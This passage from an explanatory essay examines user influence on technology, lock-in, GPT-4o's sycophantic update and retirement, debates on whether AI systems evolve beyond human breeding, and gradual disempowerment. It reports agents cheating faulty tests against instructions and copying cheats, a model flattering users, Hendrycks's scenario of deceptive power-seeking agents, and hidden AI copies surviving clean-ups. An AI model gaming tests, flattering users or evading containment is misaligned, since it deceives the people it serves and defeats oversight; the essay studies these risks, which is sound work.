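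Users therefore influenced the bicycle's form, and so did people who refused to ride the high-wheeler. But the refusers had influence because makers thought they could sell them something else. A group that had the same trouble with the high-wheeler but no money to spend would have had much less effect on its successor.

Eric von Hippel, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that users also create variants. His 1976 study of 111 innovations in scientific instruments found that users had invented, built and first tested about 80% of those that made the instruments significantly more useful. In a later survey he worked on, about 19% of mountain bikers had developed or modified equipment for their own use. A representative British survey, which he and colleagues published in 2012, found that 6.1% of adults, or about 2.9 million people, had created or modified a consumer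 product in the previous three years.

These findings only partly answer the complaint that users merely choose from what firms offer, because they apply to some users and some technologies. The scientists in the 1976 study had laboratories and rare skills, and about 94% of British adults had modified nothing. *User producer interaction in context* (Nahuis, Moors and Smits, 2012) explains that user innovation is most likely when a technology is flexible and when an industry sells mass products to people with varied needs. For example, anyone with a workshop can alter a bicycle frame, but airline passengers can't change a plane's engine.

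### Buyers, designers and bystanders

The first premise is true, but adoption does not guarantee survival. A product that many people still use disappears if its maker withdraws it and nobody else can supply it. Bicycles are fairly safe from this because any competent metalworker can copy one, but if a program runs only on its owner's computers, the owner can end everyone's access in an afternoon.

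The second premise equates buyers with users, who are often different people. Hospitals, for example, choose the scanners their patients lie in. If AI systems come to choose and buy products on people's behalf, even the buyer's decision will be less clearly a human one. Users also differ greatly in influence. Nahuis and colleagues describe a comparison of two road navigation technologies. One relied on existing broadcasting equipment and needed car owners as its early users. The other relied on new infrastructure and needed large cities and the managers of municipal fleets. Because firms competing for a market must win over their first users, they may adjust the design to suit them, leaving later users with a product made to fit those early customers.

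Producers may also shape what users want. The sociologist Steve Woolgar studied usability trials of a computer and concluded in 1991 that designers "configure" the user, meaning that they define who the users are and set limits on what they are likely to do. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams, in *Method Matters in the Social Study of Technology*, think Woolgar reached this conclusion partly because he looked only at the designers' side. When Mackay and colleagues studied a technology's use as well as its design, they found that users and pressures inside the designers' own organisation also configured the designers. Influence in both directions can still be very unequal. A designer can change every user's habits at once by moving a button, but a user's complaint is only one of many that the designer receives.

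Even perfect control of technology by its users would leave out everyone else. Nahuis and colleagues distinguish users who help to develop a technology from "implicated actors", who feel its effects but are hardly visible during its development. Drivers may get exactly the cars they want, for example, while someone who lives beside a motorway and doesn't drive still hears the noise. Users could therefore direct technology without the public as a whole directing it.

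The writer Kevin Kelly gives a different reason for doubt in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He calls the whole system of interacting technologies the "technium" and argues that it has tendencies of its own, including ones towards greater complexity, diversity and efficiency. The "wants" of the title are a metaphor for these tendencies. Kelly thinks that societies still influence the particular forms technology takes, but that physical constraints and earlier inventions largely determine its broad course.

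Users might be the source of these tendencies, which would undermine the objection. If most buyers in every generation prefer lamps that burn less fuel, that preference is enough to make lamps more efficient over centuries. To show that the system has a direction independent of its users, Kelly would need to identify outcomes that free and well-informed choices do not explain by themselves.

### How free choices lock in an outcome

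The economist W. Brian Arthur built a model with such outcomes. It appeared in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Users arrive one at a time in random order. Each user knows what both technologies currently offer, adopts the better one and keeps it. The technologies show increasing returns: each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. When more people use a word processor, for instance, each user has more colleagues who can open its files and more people who can explain it.

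Suppose that there are two equally common groups. One prefers A by 4 units of value and the other prefers B by 4 units, and each earlier adopter adds 1 unit to a technology's value. If n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> are the numbers who have adopted each so far, a new user gets the following value, counting from the base value of the technology that user likes less:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
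|---|---|---|
| User who prefers A | 4 + n<sub>A</sub> | n<sub>B</sub> |
| User who prefers B | n<sub>A</sub> | 4 + n<sub>B</sub> |

At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B, d = n<sub>A</sub> − n<sub>B</sub>, rises or falls by 1 with each arrival, like a coin toss. A lead of 4 exactly cancels the preference of people who favor the technology that is behind, and we can assume that they still follow their taste at that point. Once A leads by 5, even people who prefer B do better with A. They adopt it, the lead grows, and B never gets another user. The same happens in reverse if B gets 5 ahead.

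By the mathematics of random walks, if A leads by d adoptions, the market locks in after 25 − d² more adoptions on average, and A wins with probability (5 + d)/10. From an even start, lock-in takes 25 adoptions on average, and the two technologies are equally likely to win. If the first three users all prefer A, its chance of winning rises to 80%, whereas the thousandth user has no effect on the outcome.

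Although every user chose freely, the outcome meets only the first part of the three-part test of control. It depends on what users do, but nobody planned it, and no user can revise it. About half of later users also end up with the technology they would have liked less if the two had been equally popular.

Lock-in can also leave everybody worse off. Suppose all users have the same tastes, and technology A starts at 10 units of benefit and gains 1 with each adopter, while B starts at 8 and gains 3. The first user sensibly picks A, and so does everyone afterwards. The eleventh user gets 20 units from A, but would have got 38 from B if the first ten had chosen B.

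Arthur's favourite real example was the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters that way in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and nearly all manufacturers adopted it. It stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. Arthur repeats a report that the rival Dvorak keyboard is 35% faster, but people still dispute how bad QWERTY is, so the example is more reliable evidence that conventions persist than of how much harm they do.

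The model also leaves out advertising, price cuts and waiting to see what others will do. Arthur acknowledged that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of popularity level off, and that many technologies do not show increasing returns. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted into the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton. Scott Page writes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that the 1989 paper changed economists' general belief that markets choose the best technology into a belief that they do so only in some circumstances. The argument that users direct technology needs the same qualification. Users' choices add up to roughly what users want when one person's adoption of a product does not affect its value to others, but they may not when it does.

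### Getting out of a lock-in

If users' individual choices don't set the overall direction of technology because users choose separately, they might do better by acting together, for example through regulation, open standards or organised groups of users.

Arthur advised governments to act early. In the example with two equal groups, a subsidy of 2 units for B from the beginning raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, because people who prefer A switch once B is 3 ahead, while people who prefer B hold out until A is 7 ahead. After lock-in, the same subsidy achieves nothing. If A leads by 50, somebody who prefers B still gets 46 units more from A, and the subsidy would have to make up the whole difference. But Arthur recognised that the beginning is also when a government knows least about which technology will turn out better.

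Late intervention can work if it is strong enough. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, argue that a lock-in holds because a market and a technology have adapted to each other, and that breaking it takes a third selection force, such as political decision-making. Regulation can therefore give a society control over a technology without giving that control to its users. In Sweden, for example, people drove on the left, and no driver could sensibly change sides alone. The government moved all traffic to the right overnight in September 1967, although about 83% of voters had rejected the change in a 1955 referendum.

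Open standards remove part of the cause of lock-in. If A and B can work together, as different email services do, a new adopter of either adds value to both. In the model, n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> then count equally on both sides and cancel out, so each group keeps the technology it prefers. But people can still become locked in to the standard itself. Any manufacturer may build a QWERTY keyboard, and this has not helped typists switch to another layout.

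Users can also organise. Hyysalo and colleagues cite research on groups of business-software customers that influence what vendors develop. Nahuis and colleagues note that consumer and patient organisations are usually better informed than individual users and have better access to developers. These organisations come closest to turning users' separate choices into a shared intention, but their members are people who care enough to join, and they may not ask for what most users want.

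### GPT-4o as a test

The roughly two-year history of GPT-4o, an AI model that OpenAI launched in May 2024, tests most of these claims. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was the default model in the chatbot ChatGPT for 451 days. During that time, users influenced it first by rating its answers and later by protesting.

OpenAI improves its models by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI based its decision on the users' response and finished releasing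 the update on 25 April.

The new version of GPT‑4o flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked harmless together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

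User selection worked very efficiently here. Ratings identified the answers users liked, and training made the model produce more like them. But people rate an answer seconds after reading it, when a compliment is pleasant and its effects have not yet appeared. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was watching when it reversed the update, so users helped both to produce the flattering model and to remove it. Which of their reactions prevailed depended on what OpenAI measured and how much weight it gave each measurement.

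In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested, and within days OpenAI brought back GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from those days with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described dependence on it for work. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai found that posts about lost choice were more likely to use the language of rights.

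These posts came from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. A small, vocal group got a large company to reverse its decision in under a week, which is evidence that organised users have power but poor evidence of what users in general wanted.

The reversal was temporary, and OpenAI set its terms. Wu reports that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

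That figure is less decisive than it looks. By then GPT-4o was an older option for paying subscribers, not the default, so many people who might have used it never had the choice. And 0.1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025 would still be 500,000 people. A bicycle with that many devoted riders would easily find a manufacturer, but no other company could take over GPT-4o without OpenAI's permission, because OpenAI has never published the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

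Some users tried to get around the retirement of GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that people were making imitations before it happened. Software developers could still use GPT-4o itself through OpenAI's API, though Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the end of that access too. In October 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a campaigner proposed that OpenAI release the weights of models it no longer develops, comparing this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. Releasing the weights would let users keep using a model after its maker lost interest in it, as bicycle riders have always been able to do with their bicycles.

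Users changed the direction of this technology to a limited extent. Their protest delayed GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT by about six months. OpenAI also says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and more settings for warmth and tone, so these successors kept some of what people liked in GPT-4o. Of the four grades of control, users changed the timing and had some influence on the variants. They could not keep the variant they wanted, and OpenAI decided at every stage how to respond to them.

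Users could switch to a competitor, but Wu points out that another model is not a real alternative if people cannot bring their established ways of working to it. This resembles Arthur's lock-in, except that it happens to each person separately. A user who has spent a year learning to work with one model has created much of its value through their own effort, and loses that value by leaving.

### What users would endorse on reflection

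Whether users got what they wanted depends on which of their preferences count. A preference counts for more if the person would still hold it after seeing its longer-term effects, learning what makes the product appealing and trying the alternatives. The ratings behind the April 2025 update fairly clearly fail this test, because few people who approved of a flattering answer would, on reflection, choose an adviser that encourages their worst impulses.

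The attachment to GPT-4o is harder to judge. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to actively oppose its removal. This is a stronger form of Woolgar's point, since the product would help create the preference that keeps it in service. If AI systems last longer because they win people's loyalty, a kind of natural selection could favor attachment without anyone intending it.

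But affection that a product has caused is not necessarily mistaken. People become attached to teachers and home towns through long exposure, and few people think this alone discredits the attachment. Some of the campaigners had also tried the newer models and still preferred GPT-4o more than a year after it was first removed, which suggests that their preference was considered. Wu examined 61,846 posts and found reasons for preferring GPT-4o that had little to do with companionship, such as doubts about whether the replacements were adequate. However, all of the posts carried the campaign's hashtag, so they leave out people who missed GPT-4o for a week and then forgot about it. It would be more informative to ask a random sample of former users, some months later, which model they wished they had.

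Such a survey takes time, and so does the reflection it would measure. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, retired it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. The users of GPT-5.1 had four months to work out what they wanted, compared with nineteen years for the bicycle's riders and makers. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that in November 2026 users were again mourning a model that OpenAI was about to replace.

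## Whether AI systems are bred by people or evolve on their own

Developers select among AI systems whenever they keep some versions and discard others. If people set the criteria and control reproduction, the process is a kind of breeding, or domestication. OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o fits this description. Selection can also occur with nobody directing it, as it does among wild animals. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether AI systems could come to evolve that way, and how soon. The answer matters for human control because breeders can influence how a species changes.

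### Three conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires genes or living things. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems can meet all three.

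AI systems vary because individuals, companies and armed forces want different things from them and adapt general models to their own needs. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers copy them, modify them, or reuse the same data and methods to train replacements. AI systems can also come to resemble one another through imitation, without one descending from the other. Accurate, efficient systems attract more users and imitators than poor ones. Hendrycks compares AI systems to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as more websites failed to work in it, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Chrome's rivals now imitate Chrome.

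Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. If z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is the number of successors it leaves, and Z and W are the averages of z and w, then

ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(wΔz) / W.

The covariance measures how strongly the trait is associated with leaving successors. The last term allows for imperfect copying, where Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its successors. Suppose that half of a company's AI systems bend a rule when doing so is advantageous (z = 1), half never do (z = 0), and copying is exact. If each rule-bender leaves three successors and each of the others leaves one, W is 2, the covariance is 0.5, and the share of rule-benders rises from 50% to 75%. If managers instead make three copies of each honest system and one of each rule-bender,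 the share falls to 25%. The equation covers both cases because it includes the number of successors but not who made them or why, and much of the later dispute is about those omissions.

### Why competition might produce selfish AI

Hendrycks mainly worries about the traits that competition among companies and armed forces would select for. In his scenario, firms hand more and more decisions to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because agents are cheaper than staff and a firm that holds back loses business. Firms adopt whichever agents get the best results. An agent that will break the law when it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that always obeys it, so it tends to do better by a narrow measure of results. Rivals copy the successful agents, the agents begin to design their own successors, and people check fewer of the changes. After many rounds, deception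 and power-seeking are common, although no firm asked for them.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, does this without malice when it makes infected ants climb to the tips of grass blades, where grazing animals eat them and become its next hosts. The speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, and Hendrycks expects that millions or even billions of AI generations could fit into one human lifetime.

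Hendrycks's argument extends Dafoe's theory that competition pushes societies to adopt the same powerful technologies. If Hendrycks is right, competition also shapes how those technologies behave, and does so faster than the people using them can respond. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this competition. Without it, his argument holds only if the agents that get the best results for their owners are the deceptive ones, which depends partly on what buyers and courts punish.

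### Dogs and Darwinian spaces

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses a broad meaning of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and then a narrow one, blind selection, to predict selfishness. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience. They either kill dogs that attack people or keep those dogs from breeding.

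Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces" to show how much evolutionary processes differ. In a Darwinian space, each evolving population has a position on several scales, such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves, whether small changes in design usually have small effects on success, and whether success depends on an individual's own traits or on luck. Populations in one corner evolve in the textbook way, and those further away are less typical. Empires are a less typical case because they can outgrow one another without having offspring. Boudry and Friederich add a scale for how far intelligent agents direct the process, which they consider the most important one for AI.

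| | Typical wild population | AI systems so far |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small, random changes | Often large, deliberate changes |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many systems, including competitors' |
| Selection | By the environment | By developers, buyers and regulators |
| Control of reproduction | The organisms themselves | People |

Control of reproduction is also the usual test of domestication. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Domesticated animals can still be dangerous, as fighting dogs show, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. But if people control reproduction, the result depends on what the breeders want.

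Boudry and Friederich also doubt that markets select for danger. Flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than an aircraft and its makers understand less about how it works. Another difference is that a plane crash is widely reported and people know whose plane it was, whereas an AI agent that quietly misleads its owner's competitors may only increase its owner's profits.

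Their argument is better as an answer to Hendrycks than as reassurance about human control. They expect that highly intelligent AI systems would plan their own improvement instead of leaving it to chance, so the systems' evolution would not be blind. But people would not control it either, because the AI systems would do the breeding, which is a third possibility besides people breeding AI and nobody breeding it.

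### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. They worry about ecosystem scenarios because, in decades of experiments with digital evolution, selfish replication reliably produced cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

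Tierra is their example of an ecosystem. Small programs copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time over many generations, and nobody chose the winners. Parasitic programs appeared, and then parasites of those programs. Their example of a technique moving in this direction is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves AI agents that write and improve code. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, tests the new version and keeps it if it is good enough.

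In a long response, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that people chose the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests, which involve fixing software bugs and solving coding problems. Success on these tests largely determines which agents produce modified offspring, so the system is a breeding programme. This seems right about selection, but people have given up control of variation, since an AI system writes every new version. The trait being selected is also unusual, because a better coding agent may be better at producing the next one, whereas a better ear of corn is no better at breeding corn. Selecting for that trait speeds up the process that people have to supervise.

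### How far the comparison with breeding holds

A shortened version of Boudry's response appeared in the same journal in July 2026 with a reply from the paper's authors. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how much protection breeding offers in the meantime.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and change the model. Müller and colleagues think selection by many users, hobbyists and competitors looks more like ecology than breeding. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then prefer versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may prefer versions that get past filters. Boudry replies that having many breeders is normal. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops, often without meaning to, and dog breeders wanted such different things that no single type of dog took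 over. If people breed addictive AI, Boudry argues, the harm will come from what its makers wanted, as it does with cigarettes.

Boudry is right that selection by many people is not blind selection. But a thousand breeders may each control their own kennel while nobody controls what happens to dogs in general. Decentralised breeding then resembles the unplanned footpath across a field. It passes the first part of the test of control but may fail the other two.

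Müller and colleagues also argue that breeders could safely be careless because they selected for traits such as fur colour and the taste of milk, which do not make an animal harder to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, "closing the very gap that enables human control". This overstates the contrast, since breeders also changed dogs' obedience. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which has surpassed every grandmaster and is as easy to switch off as ever, but it is a poor guide to AI agents. In their earlier paper, Boudry and Friederich noted that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and that companies have strong incentives to build systems that have one. Greater intelligence may not make a system try to escape control, but it makes any such tendency harder to contain.

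People who breed AI systems have to judge them, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say in *Reply to Boudry* that people will inevitably judge complex systems by their behaviour alone, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But dog breeders could tolerate rare failures because one bad-tempered dog bites only a few people, whereas a fault in an AI model is present in every copy. If testers run 10,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures.

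Deception makes testing harder. Boudry thinks that current models only appear to deceive, because nothing about a deployed model's future spread depends on whether it fools anyone. Even if this is true, developers who rely on false information will select the wrong models. Boudry also notes that companies retrain models that show deceptive behaviour, but they can only do so when they notice it. If 10 of 100 versions deceive and testers catch 8, deception becomes rarer, but the 2 deceptive versions left are the ones the tests missed.

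Imperfect containment could have a similar effect on AI systems that copy themselves. Müller and colleagues compare it to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose there are a million unauthorised copies of an AI system, 1,000 of them can hide well, and each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those that hide. After two clean-ups, about 350 copies are left, 71% of which can hide. If these survivors multiply, the next clean-up will be far less effective.

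Boudry accepts this and expects a long arms race in which neither side wins. Defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But most computer viruses do not mutate, as Boudry and Friederich wrote when they listed them as a marginal case of evolution, so that record is less reassuring about AI that evolves. Boudry also concedes that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but expects that domesticated AI would help people fight feral AI. For that to work, the domesticated systems would have to be at least as capable as the feral ones and stay domesticated.

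According to Müller and colleagues, AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so. They say this makes an ecosystem scenario possible, but do not claim that evolution caused it. Because the possible harm includes the collapse of society, they want governments to regulate now under the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay. Boudry replies that precaution also does harm, and gives the example of blindness that Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop rich in vitamin A, could have prevented. But Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree little in practice.

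### Breeding towards the wrong target

People can keep control of reproduction and still get something they did not want. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, show this in a mathematical model. In each generation, everyone in a population faces the same conditions. One action succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the alternative succeeds. If a share f of a lineage takes the first action, the lineage grows fastest when f equals p, because some of its members then succeed whatever happens. At any other f, the growth it loses per generation is

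R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

If p is 0.7 and f is 0.5, R is about 0.08, so the lineage is typically about 8% smaller at the end of each generation than it could have been.

They compare three ways of adapting. In Darwinian evolution, individuals cannot change the behaviour they inherit, and progress can be extremely slow if the best behaviour starts out rare. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, they also decide how many variants of themselves to create, test them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution the slowest.

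Suppose that the test is wrong and rewards agents for approaching 0.5 when the right answer is 0.7. Their scores improve until the agents look perfect, but they go on losing 8% per generation. Trying more variants only gets them to the wrong answer sooner. Natural selection acts on real results instead of test scores, so it can eventually correct the population, but this may be slow.

The model is very simple and includes no human overseer who might notice the mistake. Still, it shows why a good criterion matters more as search becomes easier. Mathematical proof has an almost ideal criterion. Lo and Zhao describe how about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents reached a solution in about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours translating it into a language in which a computer could check every step. Few other goals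 have such a reliable test. The user ratings that helped make GPT-4o flatter people were a much worse one.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Boudry and Friederich expect people to weed out undesirable traits in AI systems. Vaid (2026) provides a test of this expectation in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests rejected correct code. The instructions forbade agents to get around the test and told them to report any task they could not complete, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rule.

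Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when one extra sentence told them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did.

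Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the code and reject bad submissions. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. Rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could still learn from them, whereas an aggressive dog that a breeder kills has no more puppies. Stating that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the system had accepted a cheat and much less well afterwards.

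Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents and did not label any work as accepted. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. People had not approved any of the cheats, though the agents could still run people's faulty test.

The models themselves did not evolve. Their weights stayed fixed throughout, and no model left more descendants because it cheated. The cheats came closer to evolving, since ways of solving the problem varied, agents took them from one another, and some spread faster. For a few rounds, this met Lewontin's conditions, though only in the loose sense in which a rumour evolves. But little of it lasted. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem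 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid also does not report that the cheats improved as they spread, as they might have over a long line of inherited changes.

Imitation is therefore a better description than evolution. It could become evolution if developers let accepted cheats into a shared memory or into the next models' training data, though Vaid leaves open whether this would make the habit last. Boudry and Friederich's view still holds in a weaker form, which is that people can control which models exist without controlling which habits spread among them.

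The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this, which would be evidence that breeding can work. However, another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more readily than a rival did. Most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model and every task was a programming problem, so the percentages may not apply to other work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which unwanted behaviour spread through a swarm of OpenAI agents that shared a message board. This incident is harder to interpret because the agents that found the board had probably been looking for ways to cheat already, so contact with the others may have changed them less than it seems. Vaid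 avoided this problem by deciding which agents would see a cheat.

### Signs that people are no longer the breeders

Müller and colleagues' distinction is hard to use in regulation without a way to tell which scenario a system is in. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose to assess five properties:

- whether the system can start new copies of itself,
- whether its memories, tools or code persist in later versions,
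- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting itself,
- whether rewards, markets or attempts at evasion select among the variants, and
- whether it can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

They would also require developers of powerful agents to record which version came from which, and would forbid agents from acquiring computing power or deploying themselves without supervision. These rules are clear, but most are prohibitions rather than the measured thresholds the title suggests. Many useful agents already remember, revise their instructions and browse the web, but the ability to start copies without permission matters most, because domestication depends on controlling reproduction.

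If a lasting population of AI systems reproduced without anyone's permission, passed on their changes and survived attempts to remove them, that would show that people were no longer the breeders. A single unauthorised copy would not be enough, just as one escaped dog is not a feral population. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* sets an older and stricter test, which requires machines to replicate entirely without human help and to keep getting better at it. Müller and colleagues themselves say that evolvable AI may only be taking its first steps.

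Another sign would be a trait that keeps spreading even though people recognise it and select against it. Lineage records could reveal this. If developers consistently approve versions with the trait less often, and it still becomes more common over several generations, something other than their approval is determining which versions leave successors. The existence of harmful AI would not be enough to show that AI systems evolve on their own, because people sometimes breed harmful things on purpose.

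People could also lose the role of breeder without any AI system escaping, if AI systems set the tests for their successors and people could no longer change those tests or reject the result. Anthropic's figures for automated research do not establish that this has happened, because a company can delegate research to AI and still make the decisions itself. Outsiders would find the change hard to detect, since managers might still sign the approvals. Useful evidence would include how often managers reject a successor that AI evaluators recommend, and whether the developer then builds something different.

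## What happens to human influence when human work is no longer needed

Most people will never train an AI system or decide whether to release one, but they influence technology because firms and governments depend on their work, money, votes and attention, which they can withhold. If AI systems come to do most of the work, and much of the buying, governing and creating, people will have less to withhold. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation. It could happen without any AI system escaping or seeking power.

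### Four levers of ordinary influence

| Lever | How people use it on technology | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Engineers refuse a project, staff strike, graduates avoid an industry | Employers can use AI workers instead |
| Money | Customers buy, boycott or donate | Wages, most people's main income, shrink |
| Votes | Voters elect governments that fund, tax or ban technologies | Governments depend less on citizens' taxes and cooperation |
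| Cultural attention | Audiences make some technologies admired and others shameful | AI systems produce and spread most of what people see |

Labour supports the other levers more than the table suggests. Most people have money to spend because they work, and a government that ignores its voters has to worry about strikes. Votes are the only lever that people hold in roughly equal amounts, and even votes depend on somebody carrying out the result.

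### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. People control institutions explicitly when they vote, boycott or strike. They also influence institutions implicitly, because nothing gets done without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence matters more and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

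Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee, which reaches the customer through the work of farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas. Most of them are only trying to earn a living, and the customer can pay because the customer works too. Household spending makes up about 70% of US output, so firms mostly make what people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to other jobs. AI might do those other jobs as well. Competition would then push firms to let AI systems make decisions, as in Hendrycks's scenario. People would also stop training for work they expected to disappear, which would make them easier to replace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar cycle, in which firms need more AI to keep up with operations that AI already runs, until people lack the skills to take back control.

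Culture has so far needed people to carry its ideas and customs. Harmful ones can spread, but a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them. This check weakens if AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to each other. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example: Sydney, an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

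States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. This need gave governments a reason to provide schools and extend political rights, and Kulveit and colleagues credit it with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Even a dictator depends on soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Automated police and weapons would remove that check, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages.

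The historical part of this argument is too simple, because being needed gives people influence only if they can refuse to work. Slave owners depended entirely on the labour of enslaved people and did very little for them. Many people gained the freedom to refuse through long political struggles. But the example of slavery doesn't support the view that people will keep their influence once nobody needs them, since enslaved people could still harm their owners' interests by slowing down, running away or revolting.

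### How a loss in one place weakens the others

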